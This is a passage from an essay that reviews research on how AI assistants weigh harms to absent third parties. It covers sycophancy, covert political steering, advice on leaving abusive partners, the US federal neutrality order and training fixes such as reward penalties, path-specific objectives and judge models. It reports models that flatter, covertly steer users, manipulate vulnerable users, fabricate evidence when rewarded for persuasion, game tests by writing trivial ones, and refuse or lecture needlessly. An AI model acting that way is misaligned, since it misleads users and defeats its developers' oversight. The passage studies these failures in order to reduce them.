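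- Lecturing: it writes the speech, but only after two paragraphs on compassion.
- Withholding help: it declines, and suggests that he talk to the shelter's organisers.
- Covert steering: it deliberately gives him weak arguments, so that he will lose confidence in his case.
- Taking sides: it writes him a dull speech, and writes a stirring one for a neighbour who supports the shelter.

The man can skip a lecture, and if the assistant refuses, he can write the speech himself. But he can't tell that the assistant has weakened his arguments on purpose, and he would have to compare speeches with his neighbour to discover the favouritism. Covert steering and taking sides are therefore harder for users to correct than lecturing or refusing, even though they annoy users less.

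### How people take unrequested advice

In *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026), 158 Americans told a chatbot about an imagined plan, and the chatbot tried to correct it in a sentence or two. Some plans, such as eating fast food, mainly affected the participant. Others affected society: flying to visit a relative, watering the garden with a hose, or not voting. One group got a blunt correction ("You should not use a hosepipe") and another got a polite suggestion.

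| Reaction | Blunt | Polite |
|---|---|---|
| Anger (1 to 7) | 2.45 | 1.73 |
| Sense of a threat to their freedom (1 to 7) | 2.75 | 2.00 |
| Persuasiveness (1 to 7) | 2.62 | 3.44 |
| Answers describing no effect on the plan | 52% | 27% |
| Answers describing a change of plan | 11% | 33% |

Participants found the blunt correction less persuasive when the plan affected society (2.39) than when it affected themselves (2.84). One complained that the chatbot "had no place in pushing me to vote or not", and a few wanted to stick to their plan out of spite.

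Even the blunt version made few people very angry. Every participant got some kind of correction, so the experiment can't show whether bluntness is worse than silence. But it probably understates the resentment, because the scenarios described people who had already resolved to fly less or save water. The chatbot was reminding them of their own goals. Someone who has never worried about flying is likely to take the same remark worse.

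Politeness has its own drawback, since some participants found the polite chatbot bland and expected to forget what it said. It can also fail with people who resent the subject. In the Reddit experiment by Foote and colleagues, the chatbot sometimes prompted reflection by telling stories or citing norms of good behaviour, but participants often found this condescending. One replied "This is silly and unnecessary" to a long suggestion about civility.

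### When the absent partner gets too much consideration

A lecture mostly wastes the user's time. Concern for an absent person can do more damage if that person is mistreating the user.

van Nuenen (2026), in *Recognition Without Authorization*, compared the advice of language models with that of a Reddit forum about relationships. He gave four models the text of 11,565 posts, without any instructions, and set each reply beside the highest-voted substantial comment from a human reader. The models came from four companies: OpenAI's GPT-4.1-nano, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, Mistral's Ministral 8B and DeepSeek's v3.2.

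His main measure came from two lists of words. One contained words about leaving, such as "break up", "divorce" and "walk away". The other contained words about staying, such as "forgive", "compromise" and "communicate". For each set of replies, he calculated

leave ratio = leaving words ÷ (leaving words + staying words)

| Posts | Human comments | Models |
|---|---|---|
| All 11,565 | 0.58 | 0.20 to 0.40 |
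| 891 that all four models classified as involving harm | 0.64 | 0.39 on average |
| 153 where at least 70% of comments leaned towards leaving | 0.87 | 0.34 to 0.57 |

Most of the 153 posts described abuse, infidelity or threats to safety. The models often identified the problem and used terms such as "red flag" about as often as people on the forum did, but they used language about leaving only about half as much. They tended to write "you deserve respect" where people wrote "you can leave". The ratio of phrases permitting or suggesting action to phrases of sympathy or affirmation was about five to one in human comments and about one to four in the models' replies.

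In one post, a woman wrote that her husband monitored her phone and had started timing her trips to the grocery shop. The top comment told her she didn't need his permission to live her life and should start planning her exit. GPT-4.1-nano called her frustration understandable and suggested an open conversation about boundaries, and perhaps couples counselling. Domestic abuse services commonly advise against joint counselling with a controlling partner, who may punish the victim afterwards for what she said there.

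Models also asked users to consider the partner's perspective more often than people did, GPT-4.1-nano at 10 times the human rate and Ministral at 32 times. But the human rate was close to zero, so even Ministral used roughly one such phrase per 3,000 characters, or about one in a long reply. That is no more than the one mention that would be reasonable in the sisters' quarrel.

The models in Van Nuenen's study responded to clearer cases, but from a much lower starting point than humans. Between all posts and the 153 clearest, the human ratio rose from 0.58 to 0.87 and the models' average from about 0.30 to 0.46, an increase of about half for each. These figures support a weaker claim than his conclusion that the models cap firm advice however clear the case is. The gap on the 153 posts is also partly due to his choosing posts where many commenters urged leaving.

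The word lists are also crude. A reply that urged a woman to leave and to communicate her plans to a friend would score as half in favour of staying. But two people compared 50 pairs of replies by hand and confirmed the general direction of the result. All four models were small and cheap, and stronger ones may behave differently.

Most importantly, nobody knows what happened to the posters. Forum readers hear one side, bear none of the consequences, and upvote certainty. Van Nuenen uses their advice for comparison and doesn't assume it is correct. Some of the posters may have been better off with the models' caution.

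He suspects that safety training made the models cautious, but his design can't separate its effects from those of the training text. So the study doesn't show that concern for absent partners caused the caution, only that more of that concern would add to caution the models already have. A developer might correct the flattery that Cheng and colleagues measured by having its assistant always raise the other person's side. This would help the sister but make things worse for the woman with the controlling husband, who has probably heard his side many times.

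An assistant can't check either woman's story, but some mistakes would do more harm than others. If the wife has exaggerated and the assistant gives her the number of a domestic abuse service, her husband loses little. If her account is accurate and the assistant urges her to see things his way, she may stay in danger. When an account includes monitoring, threats or isolation from friends, the assistant should say that this sounds like control, tell her she may leave, help her do so safely, and leave out the appeal to his perspective.

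### Steering politely and leaning to one side

Users can't detect steering from an assistant's tone. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, the researchers told the chatbot to be respectful and neutral, to avoid taking sides, and to restate the other party's reasons before adding a new perspective. They also told it never to reveal which way it was guiding the user, so a transcript would have looked fair.

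Political slant can be just as hard to see from a single answer, so testers compare many. Schaul (2026) put more than two dozen political questions to several models for the Washington Post article *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* ChatGPT's model gave only left-leaning arguments on nearly every question and only right-leaning arguments on one. Gemini gave both sides in over 90% of its answers. Even Grok, which xAI has promoted as an alternative to left-leaning chatbots, cited left-leaning arguments more often on average.

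In a Swedish test, by contrast, most models usually landed near the political middle, according to Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026). Researchers had six models write just over 148,000 texts on 107 issues, then compared the texts with the positions of the parliamentary parties. GPT stood out for its neutral texts. Only Grok deviated significantly, on migration, crime and gender.

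The tests used different questions and tasks, so their results don't necessarily conflict. The Swedish political center is also left of the American center on many issues, such as public health care. The same answer can therefore be centrist in Stockholm and left-wing in Texas, so a developer with users in both places can't be neutral by both standards at once.

Neither test shows that concern for non-users caused the slant, but such concern could easily cause one. People disagree politically about who the victims are. On abortion, they disagree about whether the fetus is a non-user whose interests count. On gun control, one side thinks first of people who get shot and the other of people who couldn't defend themselves. An assistant trained to protect only one of these groups would take a political side even if it never mentioned a party.

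### One company's values and hundreds of millions of users

Because a popular assistant gives everyone much the same answers, even a tiny shift in opinion can decide a vote. Suppose a country is evenly split on a ballot measure, and an assistant with 100 million users there shifts their views by 0.034 SD, the estimated effect of eight weeks of hidden arguments in the experiment by Velez and colleagues. If opinions are normally distributed, the share of users who cross the midpoint is about

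0.034 × 0.40 ≈ 0.014

where 0.40 is the height of the normal curve at its centre. That is 1.4 million people, enough to decide many elections. The true effect may have been close to zero, but a developer that trained its model to persuade might well exceed it.

Everyone in the country then lives under the resulting law, including people who have never used the assistant. The developer's effort to prevent diffuse harm has had a diffuse effect on non-users, through users' attitudes. A developer that counts other harms of this kind has to count this one too.

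The effect can also occur outside elections. Van Nuenen worries that if people everywhere get the same averaged advice, communities will gradually lose their own ways of judging right and wrong. Associated Press' *AI chatbots are at risk of spreading government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports a study in which major models were likely to refuse to criticise restrictive leaders. Such refusals could extend one government's limits on speech to users in other countries. In a passage Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI's Model Spec warns of a model that privately decides "what future society should choose".

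The usual reply is that no answer is neutral. Hickok (2026) writes in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* that bias is inherent in the data and design of every AI system. Telling a mistreated wife to communicate more takes a moral position, even if nobody at the company chose it. If a developer will influence attitudes whatever it does, it might as well try to improve them.

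This reply is right that the influence can't be zero, but that doesn't make all influence equally acceptable. Open arguments in the experiments moved people much more than ordinary informative answers probably do, so a developer that sets out to persuade has more influence than one that doesn't, and it can push in the same direction on every topic. Accidental slants might partly cancel out, though the Post's results suggest that across American companies they often don't. A developer that discovers a slant in its model should therefore reduce it, and shouldn't add another just because perfect neutrality is impossible.

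The argument from concentrated influence should count for less when the value at stake is less contested. It is a strong reason not to teach users what to think about a shelter or a ballot measure, but little reason not to tell them that the assistant has heard only one side of a quarrel. If it applied to every kind of influence, it would stop an assistant from telling the father that measles is dangerous, since that is also one company's answer to millions of people. It also gives no reason to prefer flattery to a candid answer, because flattery is a company-wide policy as well.

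### The US order on ideological neutrality

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, sets two conditions for language models that US federal agencies buy. According to the text quoted in Harper's *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (2026), a model must answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty. It must also be a neutral tool that does not manipulate answers "in favor of ideological dogmas such as DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion).

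Developers must not intentionally build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. This exception allows a model to write a partisan speech for a user who asks for one.

The order covers only government purchases, and the White House wrote in it that the government should hesitate to regulate models in the private market. But in July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, asked for comments on a proposed policy statement about what PYMNTS describes as alleged political bias in chatbots (*FTC Seeks Comments On Alleged Political Bias in AI Chatbots*, 2026).

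The Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) told agencies how to apply the order. They had to write both principles into new contracts and update their procedures by 11 March 2026. Vendors must supply basic documents about the model and a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as those using paired prompts on political topics, and can end a contract if the vendor refuses to correct a violation. The memo expires after two years unless the office extends it.

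Hickok objected in March 2026 that the memo lets vendors evaluate themselves and asks agencies to change existing contracts only "to the extent practicable". Her organisation and others had warned that Grok was neither objective nor neutral, citing its claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa. The government kept using Grok, including on a Defense Department platform with more than three million users.

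The General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for much of the government, then struggled to turn neutrality into a contract clause. According to Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements*, the March 2026 draft required contractors to make commercial efforts to ensure compliance, while the June draft required them to ensure it. An industry coalition responded that contractors who don't control a model can't "guarantee model neutrality" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*).

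The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. Will (2026) found in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that it had dropped the ban on partisan or ideological judgements. Contractors must now make "reasonable efforts" towards accuracy and objectivity. The government may still test a model for "unsolicited ideological content" and suspend its use at any time. The Pentagon's guidance, dated 20 October, offers adaptable contract templates but requires compliance with the original principles.

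The clause leaves "ideological content" undefined. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said the phrase could mean very different things to different people (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). A comment on chicken farming beneath a recipe might qualify. A warning that a boy with rubella can endanger other people's pregnancies might also qualify if the official in charge distrusts vaccines, but the accuracy requirement should protect that warning when the user has asked about the vaccine.

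A vendor unsure where the boundary lies has an incentive to drop all remarks about non-users, including the useful ones. The government would then gain some of the concentrated influence that the order was meant to keep from developers. For now, this mostly affects government staff's work. It would matter more for family quarrels if companies changed their consumer models to match.

### Which safeguards help

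A developer can choose safeguards according to the failure it wants to prevent:

| Safeguard | Failure it addresses | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| One mention only | Lecturing | One sentence can still steer or take sides |
| Openness about the reason | Covert steering, and help withheld without explanation | People may be influenced even when they know |
| User control | Lecturing and withheld help | A user may switch off a remark that protects someone else |
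| Symmetry across political sides | Taking sides | Equal treatment doesn't settle who is right about the facts |

The limit of one mention should apply across conversations. The secret assistant in the experiment by Velez and colleagues raised basic income at most once per conversation, but that could still add up to many mentions over eight weeks. An assistant with memory could note that the user has heard its point about flying and not raise it again when she books her next trip.

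Openness lets a user object. If the assistant tells the woman that it left a line out of the letter because the line blames her sister for their father's death, she can add it herself. But openness doesn't cancel the influence. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) found that labels changed how people saw a flattering chatbot but not how much it influenced them. Requiring a stated reason may do more to restrain the developer, which would have to admit to deliberately giving the man weak arguments against the shelter.

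User control works only if the model changes when the user asks. On 500 of the relationship posts, van Nuenen told the models to answer as a commenter on the forum would. This closed 38% of the gap in recommendations to leave, but widened the gap in permission to act by 77%. Developers should therefore check that the model gives blunt advice when a user asks for it. Users also shouldn't be able to make the model say false things about measles, or turn off its warnings when they seem about to hurt somebody.

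A developer can check symmetry by requesting speeches for and against the shelter and comparing their quality and the number of caveats. Blank test accounts may miss part of the problem, because ChatGPT can adapt its answers to what it remembers about a user. For the Center for Information Technology Policy's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), researchers had 160 Americans ask ChatGPT the same election questions from their own accounts just before the midterms, twice with memory on and twice with it off. A model could look balanced on average while telling each side what it wants to hear. It could also pass a symmetry test by lecturing both sides equally, so the limit on repeated remarks is still needed.

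None of these safeguards would reliably protect the woman whose husband times her shopping. The assistant might suggest only once that she consider his perspective, explain openly why, and give the same advice to a husband in her position, yet still be giving her bad advice. She could turn off such remarks, but only if she already suspected the advice was bad.

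## Training an assistant to give these harms weight

Most of these safeguards describe how an assistant should answer. Whether it answers that way depends largely on its training, and ordinary training is based on the woman's opinion of a reply but not her sister's.

### How a small preference becomes a habit

The flattering replies in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* earned ratings only 9% higher than the critical ones, but training can turn a small advantage into a strong habit. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, treat training as a change in how likely the model is to give each possible reply:

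new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1

β stands for how hard the developer optimises. Suppose an untrained model flatters the woman half the time and gives a balanced answer the other half, and flattery earns a reward of 0.80 while balance earns 0.70. With β = 10, flattery becomes e^1 ≈ 2.7 times as likely as balance, or 73% of replies. With β = 30, it makes up 95%.

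Shapira and colleagues also measured how often reward models score agreement above correction. They took factual questions, added a wrong answer that the user seemed to believe, and had a model write 64 replies agreeing with the user and 64 correcting him. Public reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score on 30–40% of the questions. Picking the best-scoring of many drafts made the model agree more often on those questions and less often on the rest. The reward models therefore scored corrections higher on most questions, but they may do worse on quarrels, such as one over the sale of a house, where nobody can look up who was right.

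One user's wish for approval can also change what other users hear. In *Lowering the Bar for Everyone*, Zhang, Xie and colleagues (2026) trained a small open model in conversations with simulated users, whose emotional reactions served as the reward. Some of these users privately wanted to hear that they had done nothing wrong, and the model wasn't told which ones. The researchers varied the share of these approval-seekers from 0 to 50%, then tested the model on 1,000 Reddit posts about conflicts. For every ten percentage points added to the share, the model sided with posters who were at fault three to four percentage points more often. It had done so 34% of the time before training, and training without any approval-seekers left that rate almost unchanged.

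Asking for honesty hardly helped. Across the runs in which about a quarter or half of the simulated users wanted approval, the rate at which the model sided with at-fault posters rose by an average of 11 points when they asked it to tell them if they were wrong, and by 13 points when they made no request. The model could still distinguish posters who were at fault from those who weren't about as well as before, but it sided with both more readily. A woman who wants to know whether she wronged her sister may get a softer answer because other users wanted comfort.

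Training can also teach a model to target particular users. Williams and Carroll (2024) found in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models learned to manipulate simulated users who were vulnerable to it, even when they made up only 2% of users, and behaved well with everyone else. Zhang and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they let the model read each user's goal during training. The model then sided with approval-seekers at least 96% of the time, whether or not those users were at fault.

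Dropping users' ratings from training wouldn't remove all flattery, because ratings aren't its only source. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), one small open model accepted the user's framing of advice questions in 91% of its usable replies before it had learned from anyone's preferences. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that a model can learn flattery from another model's replies, even when the training examples have nothing to do with flattery.

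### A penalty for harm

The obvious remedy is to subtract the harm to non-users from the rating:

reward = rating − w × harm to non-users

The weight *w* says how much the harm counts. Nobody observes the sister, so the developer would need a second model to predict the harm from the conversation. Suppose the assistant tries three replies to the woman, with these invented scores:

| Reply | Rating | Predicted harm |
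|---|---|---|
| Flattering: she was right and owes her sister nothing | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Balanced: her anger makes sense, but the assistant has heard one side | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| Guilt-inducing: a loving daughter wouldn't do this to their mother | 0.75 | 0.00 |

If the assistant had only the first two replies to choose from, the penalty would work. Flattery earns 0.80 − 0.30w and balance earns 0.70 − 0.10w, so balance wins if

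0.20w > 0.10, which means w > 0.5

The guilt-inducing reply gets the woman to call, so it has no predicted harm and scores 0.75 whatever the weight. The balanced reply can never score more than 0.70, so no weight makes it the highest-scoring reply. Once *w* passes about 0.17, the guilt-inducing reply also outscores the flattering one, and its lead grows as *w* rises.

The developer wanted a fairer answer, but the penalty depends on what the woman does next, so it rewards the assistant for controlling her behaviour. A guilt trip could plausibly be rated 0.75, because a skilful one can sound like concern, and training tries so many replies that only one has to work.

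Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, show that rewarding a model for changing someone's mind can teach it to make up evidence. They had small models play the prosecutor in historical trials from London's Old Bailey, while a larger model played a juror and reported how likely it was to convict. The reward was almost entirely the change in the juror's belief. Before training, a prosecutor facing a stubborn juror made up about one piece of evidence per trial, and after 100 training steps it made up more than six. Logical argument was also associated with larger changes in belief, but the reward didn't depend on whether the methods were honest. *Moloch's Bargain* (2025) reports similar results in three other tasks, where training models to win over an audience brought small gains in performance and sharp rises in deception.

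Training may teach an assistant to use a method other than guilt. In the policy conversations that Akbulut and colleagues studied, appeals to guilt were among the most common manipulative cues, but they were associated with less change in belief and behaviour, while maligning other people was associated with more change in belief. These are only correlations, but they suggest that an assistant rewarded for getting the woman to call her sister might learn to disparage the friend who had taken her side, which would harm another non-user.

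Some models are less likely than others to pressure users when given a bad goal. *CogManip* (2026) gave models instructions such as steering the user towards a particular option or making him more dependent. With these instructions, DeepSeek-V3.2 used more emotional blackmail, while GPT-5.4 barely changed. But the models were only given instructions, and training on a bad reward could weaken whatever made GPT-5.4 robust.

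### Removing the incentive to influence the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to stop paying a system for its control over people. The first step is to draw a diagram of what causes what. For the woman and her sister, it has two paths:

reply → rating → reward

reply → woman's attitude → her conduct → harm to her sister → reward

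A system can have an incentive to control anything on a path from its action to its reward. The woman's attitude is on the second path, so an assistant trained on this reward can get more of it by changing her attitude.

The second step is to decide which parts of the diagram are "delicate". Something is delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and deliberate attempts to influence it can easily do damage. Farquhar and colleagues suggest political beliefs as an example. A developer might reasonably add a woman's feelings about her sister.

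The third step is to cut the path. The developer chooses a default reply, estimates what the woman's attitude would have been after it, and calculates the reward as if she had that attitude:

ordinary objective = reward(reply, attitude after this reply)

path-specific objective = reward(reply, attitude after the default reply)

The assistant can still change the user's attitude, but training no longer rewards it for doing so. If the developer can't simulate the default reply, the developer can use a forecast of how such attitudes normally change over time, or hold the attitude fixed at its starting point.

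The first experiment was a toy problem about fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long way earns 1 point. The short way earns 10, but a person is standing on the path, and the system can push him into the river. An ordinary system pushes him. Farquhar and colleagues then treated the person's position as delicate and calculated rewards as if he were always on the path. Pushing him now gained nothing, so the system took the long way. If he had fallen in for some other reason, it would take the short way, because it still responds to the actual state of the world.

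The second experiment simulated a service that recommends articles. Users clicked on what interested them, came back more often after good recommendations, and grew more interested in whatever topics they saw. Every few steps, the simulation replaced the least successful recommenders with copies of the most successful. Under the ordinary reward, users' tastes drifted and became easier to predict. When the researchers instead scored recommendations as if users' tastes had developed without the recommenders' influence, the drift slowed, with no meaningful loss of accuracy.

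However, even random recommendations still changed people's tastes a little, and accurate ones changed them more because they repeatedly showed users the same topics. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing the incentive makes a system safe only if the delicate thing is also "stable", meaning that unintended influence rarely does damage.

Attitudes in a quarrel don't seem stable in this sense. Suppose the default is the balanced reply, so the predicted harm through the woman's attitude is 0.10 whichever reply she gets. With *w* = 1, flattery scores 0.70, guilt 0.65 and balance 0.60. Flattery scores highest at any weight, because the penalty is the same for each reply. Using this default removes the assistant's reason to manipulate the woman, but also its only reason not to flatter her. Flattery turns her against her sister as a side effect of pleasing her, even if the assistant has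 no motive to do so.

The method would still penalise an assistant that itself emailed the sister, since that harm doesn't pass through the woman's attitude. But it would be hard to apply, because a developer would need to know what users believe. Beyond a single step, the developer would need further assumptions as well as experiments to work out the effect of one path.

Later work has mostly taken up parts of the idea. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) counts it among several attempts to remove every incentive to influence people, then addresses the harder problem of what to aim for when people's preferences may legitimately change. The father with the mistaken belief about measles shows why this matters. If the developer holds his belief fixed, the assistant gets no reward for the benefit to the baby of correcting it, so the reward has to favour accuracy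 for some other reason.

*Resist and Update* (2026) describes a method that instead reduces the effect of the user's pressure on the model's answer. It runs the model a second time on a version of the prompt without the pressure, and shifts the model's internal state towards the state from that run. Of the methods tested, only this one made the model resist pressure while still letting it respond to evidence. An assistant needs both abilities in a family quarrel. It shouldn't give way because the woman insists for the third time that she was right, but it should change its answer if she provides a bank statement showing that her sister took their mother's money.

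### Scoring the reply

A developer can avoid both problems by scoring the reply's content and ignoring its effect on the woman's attitude. Suppose a reply loses 0.20 if it leaves out the sister's possible view and 0.30 if it manipulates. The last column of the table uses these penalties, and the other columns use the earlier rules with *w* = 1.

| Reply | Rating alone | Penalty for harm | Harm with attitude held fixed | Penalties on the reply |
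|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering | **0.80** | 0.50 | **0.70** | 0.60 |
| Balanced | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.60 | **0.70** |
| Guilt-inducing | 0.75 | **0.75** | 0.65 | 0.45 |

Balance wins only in the last column. The penalties don't have to be exact, because balance wins there whenever the penalty is above 0.10 for the omission and above 0.05 for manipulation. This is a considerable advantage, since estimates of the harm can be wrong by a factor of thirty.

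The balanced reply still leaves the sister with an expected harm of 0.10, while making the user feel guilty is predicted to reduce it to 0.00. Someone who gives full weight to non-users could object that the developer is sacrificing her to avoid doing wrong itself. But the prediction relies on one side's account of a quarrel, and the user asked for advice. An assistant allowed to manipulate users whenever it predicts a good result will also do so when its prediction is wrong.

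The developer can still use evidence about outcomes when writing the scoring rules, but should not use it to reward the assistant for each call that a user makes. If an experiment with pairs of siblings found that mentioning the absent sibling's view made no difference to anyone, for example, the developer could drop that penalty.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar principle to tasks with several steps. An overseer scores each step by how useful it looks in advance, and training never uses the step's later results. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a piece of code and then wrote the code. Ordinary training taught it to write tests so simple that almost any code would pass, and the new method prevented this. The cheating could return when the overseer's scores depended on real outcomes. The researchers say the method can't cure flattery, because a single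 reply that pleases the overseer still earns its reward. Whether training discourages flattery therefore depends on what the overseer looks for.

The two penalties need careful wording. An assistant could avoid the first by flattering the woman for three paragraphs and then adding that her sister may see it differently. If that reply still earned a rating of 0.79, it would score higher than the balanced one. The score therefore has to depend on whether the other view affected the answer. The scoring rule can use the fair-answer rule's test of what an impartial adviser would mention, which also makes an exception for the woman whose husband times her shopping.

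### Written principles and a judge model

People can't read millions of replies for omissions and manipulation, so developers use a judge model, which scores each reply against written criteria. Gaebler, Isley and colleagues (2026), in *From Constitutions to Control*, built such a system from Anthropic's constitution for Claude. They turned it into 329 separate criteria, such as whether a reply overstates its certainty or gives feedback that is too harsh. The reward is a weighted sum:

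reward = weight 1 × score 1 + weight 2 × score 2 + …

The starting weights were estimated by having a model rank replies with the constitution as its guide. A developer can then change one weight without changing the others.

A judge can't always spot sycophancy in a single reply, because agreement may be sincere. Gaebler and colleagues therefore had the judge compare the reply with new replies to the same prompt with the user's opinion removed. If the substance changed, the original reply counted as sycophantic. Penalising this made the models much less sensitive to users' stated opinions, including on topics left out of the training.

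A developer could add a criterion that penalizes neglecting an absent person and raise its weight. Gaebler and colleagues didn't test this, so it isn't clear how high the weight could go before the assistant started to lecture. Their other experiments give some reason for caution. A larger weight on fulfilling requests made the models more helpful but also more harmful. Changing the weights on liberal and conservative arguments shifted the models' political leanings, so a developer could also use such weights to steer users.

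Wei and colleagues tested the penalty for manipulation more directly. They gave their courtroom models a list of 11 forbidden tactics, including threats, false promises and misrepresentation, and had a judge model subtract 0.3 from the reward for each one that appeared. The number of such tactics per trial fell by 57% in one model and 55% in the other, and by as much as 72% when the researchers first trained the model on honest examples from a stronger one.

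The models were less persuasive than those trained without the penalty, though still somewhat more persuasive than before training. That loss would matter to a prosecutor, but hardly to an assistant whose user came for advice. A more serious weakness is that the penalty removed coercion more effectively than distortion, which includes giving a slanted account of the quarrel.

Two easier remedies did poorly. Explaining the forbidden tactics in the prompt helped at first, but the effect wore off as training went on. The models sometimes identified a tactic as forbidden in their reasoning just before using it. Models trained to recognise made-up evidence learned to do so almost perfectly, but kept using about as many forbidden tactics as before.

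The judge should preferably not see how the user reacted. Zhang and colleagues replaced their simulated users' emotions with a judge's rating of the whole conversation, and the judge's instructions didn't mention agreement. About three-quarters of the effect on at-fault posters who asked for honesty remained, probably because the judge could read the users' pleased responses and rated the conversation higher for them.

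### Training against flattery

Reducing flattery would help many non-users even if the training never mentioned them. Shapira and colleagues derive a penalty that changes a model as little as possible:

corrected reward = reward − λ × agreement with a false belief

Here λ is just large enough to stop training from making the model more sycophantic than it was at the start. The paper proves that this is the smallest sufficient correction, but does not train a model with it. The correction also requires a reliable way to tell which beliefs are false, so it is more useful for the father's belief about measles than for the woman's view of her sister.

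Anthropic has trained its commercial assistant, Claude, against flattery in personal advice. Willison (2026) quotes the company's finding that an automatic classifier detected sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people sought guidance from Claude, but in 25% of those about relationships. Analytics Vidhya's *How People are Figuring Out Life With Claude* describes the training. Anthropic wrote artificial scenarios around common triggers, such as a user who supplies a lot of one-sided detail. Claude wrote two replies to each, and another copy of Claude graded them against Anthropic's description of good behaviour.

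Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4.7, which had this training, was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and that it improved in other areas too. The two models probably differ in other ways, so the training may not account for all of the improvement. The classifier checked whether Claude pushed back, held its position, praised in proportion and spoke frankly. None of these criteria concerns the absent person, so a reply could pass by telling the woman frankly that she is being too soft on her sister.

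Training a model to take no side is a poor substitute for training it to give these harms weight. In *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization*, Hatgis-Kessell, Cheng and colleagues (2026) compared their own method with this approach. When a user admitted that he didn't really love his girlfriend and had cheated on her, the neutral model replied "Your feelings are valid" and said nothing about her. The model rarely endorsed anything outright, but it still tended to soothe users and accept their accounts.

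### Putting someone in the sister's place

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' own method comes closest to giving the sister a say. For each conflict, a fixed copy of the model lists the people whose interests are at stake and keeps the three most relevant. If a user asks whether he can let an AI write his reviews for a scientific conference, for example, the list includes the researchers whose papers he is supposed to read. The model being trained then writes ten replies, some of them from these people's points of view, because its ordinary replies would nearly all take the user's side. The fixed copy plays the user and each listed person in turn, and accepts or vetoes each reply in that role. Training favours replies that everyone accepted over replies that somebody vetoed.

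The researchers trained four small open models this way. The table gives the average results. A perfect score is zero in every row.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Approves of a stated plan to do harm | 34.4% | 3.4% |
| Sides with a Reddit poster whom readers blamed | 75.0% | 34.1% |
| Clears both people when each tells their side of one conflict | 62.9% | 26.6% |
| Gap between the model's and people's approval rates in ordinary advice | 17.8 points | 8.0 points |

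These are large improvements, and the method didn't need human labels or a stronger model to supply the judgements. One model's training examples also worked for training a model four times its size. But the researchers trained a separate version for each test, so they haven't shown that a single assistant can do well on all four tests.

The method has side effects. On the Reddit posts, the trained model more often blamed people whom readers had cleared. In 27% of its replies to plans to do harm, it also wrote as if it were the injured party and described its own hurt feelings. An extra round of training cut this to 5%.

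More training isn't always better. On ordinary advice questions, one model approved 83% of the time after the first round of training, 70% after the second and 45% after the third, while people approved about half the time. To know when to stop training, the developer needs to know how often sensible people would approve.

The veto could also cause problems when one party is dangerous. A realistic simulation of the husband who times his wife's shopping would veto any reply telling her that she can leave. If every reply gets a veto, the conflict produces no training examples, and if only cautious replies survive, the model learns to be cautious with her. The paper doesn't report results for such cases separately. A developer could ask the simulated people whether a reply treats them fairly instead of whether they would accept it, though a simulated husband may not answer honestly.

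The published tests cover advice and conflicts between people. Nobody appears to have tried the method on harms to the stranger's baby in the waiting room, applicants with foreign names, or fish. A model might list the baby as a stakeholder if the father mentions measles, but it would have to guess what treatment a fish would accept.

There also don't seem to be any published results from training on ratings from real people in the non-user's position. Shapira and colleagues suspect that people who rate replies to their own questions reward agreement more than independent raters do, but they haven't tested this. If they are right, even a stranger's rating would be somewhat better than the woman's.

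A developer could start by recruiting a few hundred pairs of siblings who have quarrelled and made up. Each sibling would describe the quarrel to an assistant, and both would rate the replies to both accounts. The developer could then measure how much lower the other sibling rates a reply than the one who received it, and check whether a model playing the other sibling vetoes the same replies that the real one would.

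## Auditing for neglect and for overreach

A developer that has trained its assistant in one of these ways still has to check whether the training worked. An audit should look for two errors. Neglect means the assistant encourages an attitude that hurts somebody outside the conversation. Overreach means it lectures, steers or refuses when it should simply have answered the user. The cheapest audits examine only the assistant's replies, while the most expensive trace the consequences for people outside the conversation, such as the sister.

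### Grading the text of replies

AnimalHarmBench, a public test from 2025, checks for neglect of animals. According to Faunalytics' *Assessing Artificial Intelligence For Animal Welfare Biases*, its first version had 4,350 questions. The researchers took 1,850 from six Reddit communities about animals and made the other 2,500 by combining 50 kinds of animal with 50 question templates. Three judge models rated each reply on whether it would raise, lower or not change the risk of harm to animals.

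Replies about elephants and dolphins were more protective than replies about rodents, shrimps and sardines. Models also gave more harmful replies when asked whether it is okay to experiment on an animal than when asked whether it is problematic.

Kaņepājs and Li (2025) write in *Road to AnimalHarmBench* that they considered measuring prejudice against other species but doubted that AI companies would train their models to reduce it. They chose to measure the risk of harm instead, which proved hard to judge. In the comments, one reader pointed out that the judge models' scores correlated at only 0.35–0.40, and another put the correlation between human judges at about 0.5.

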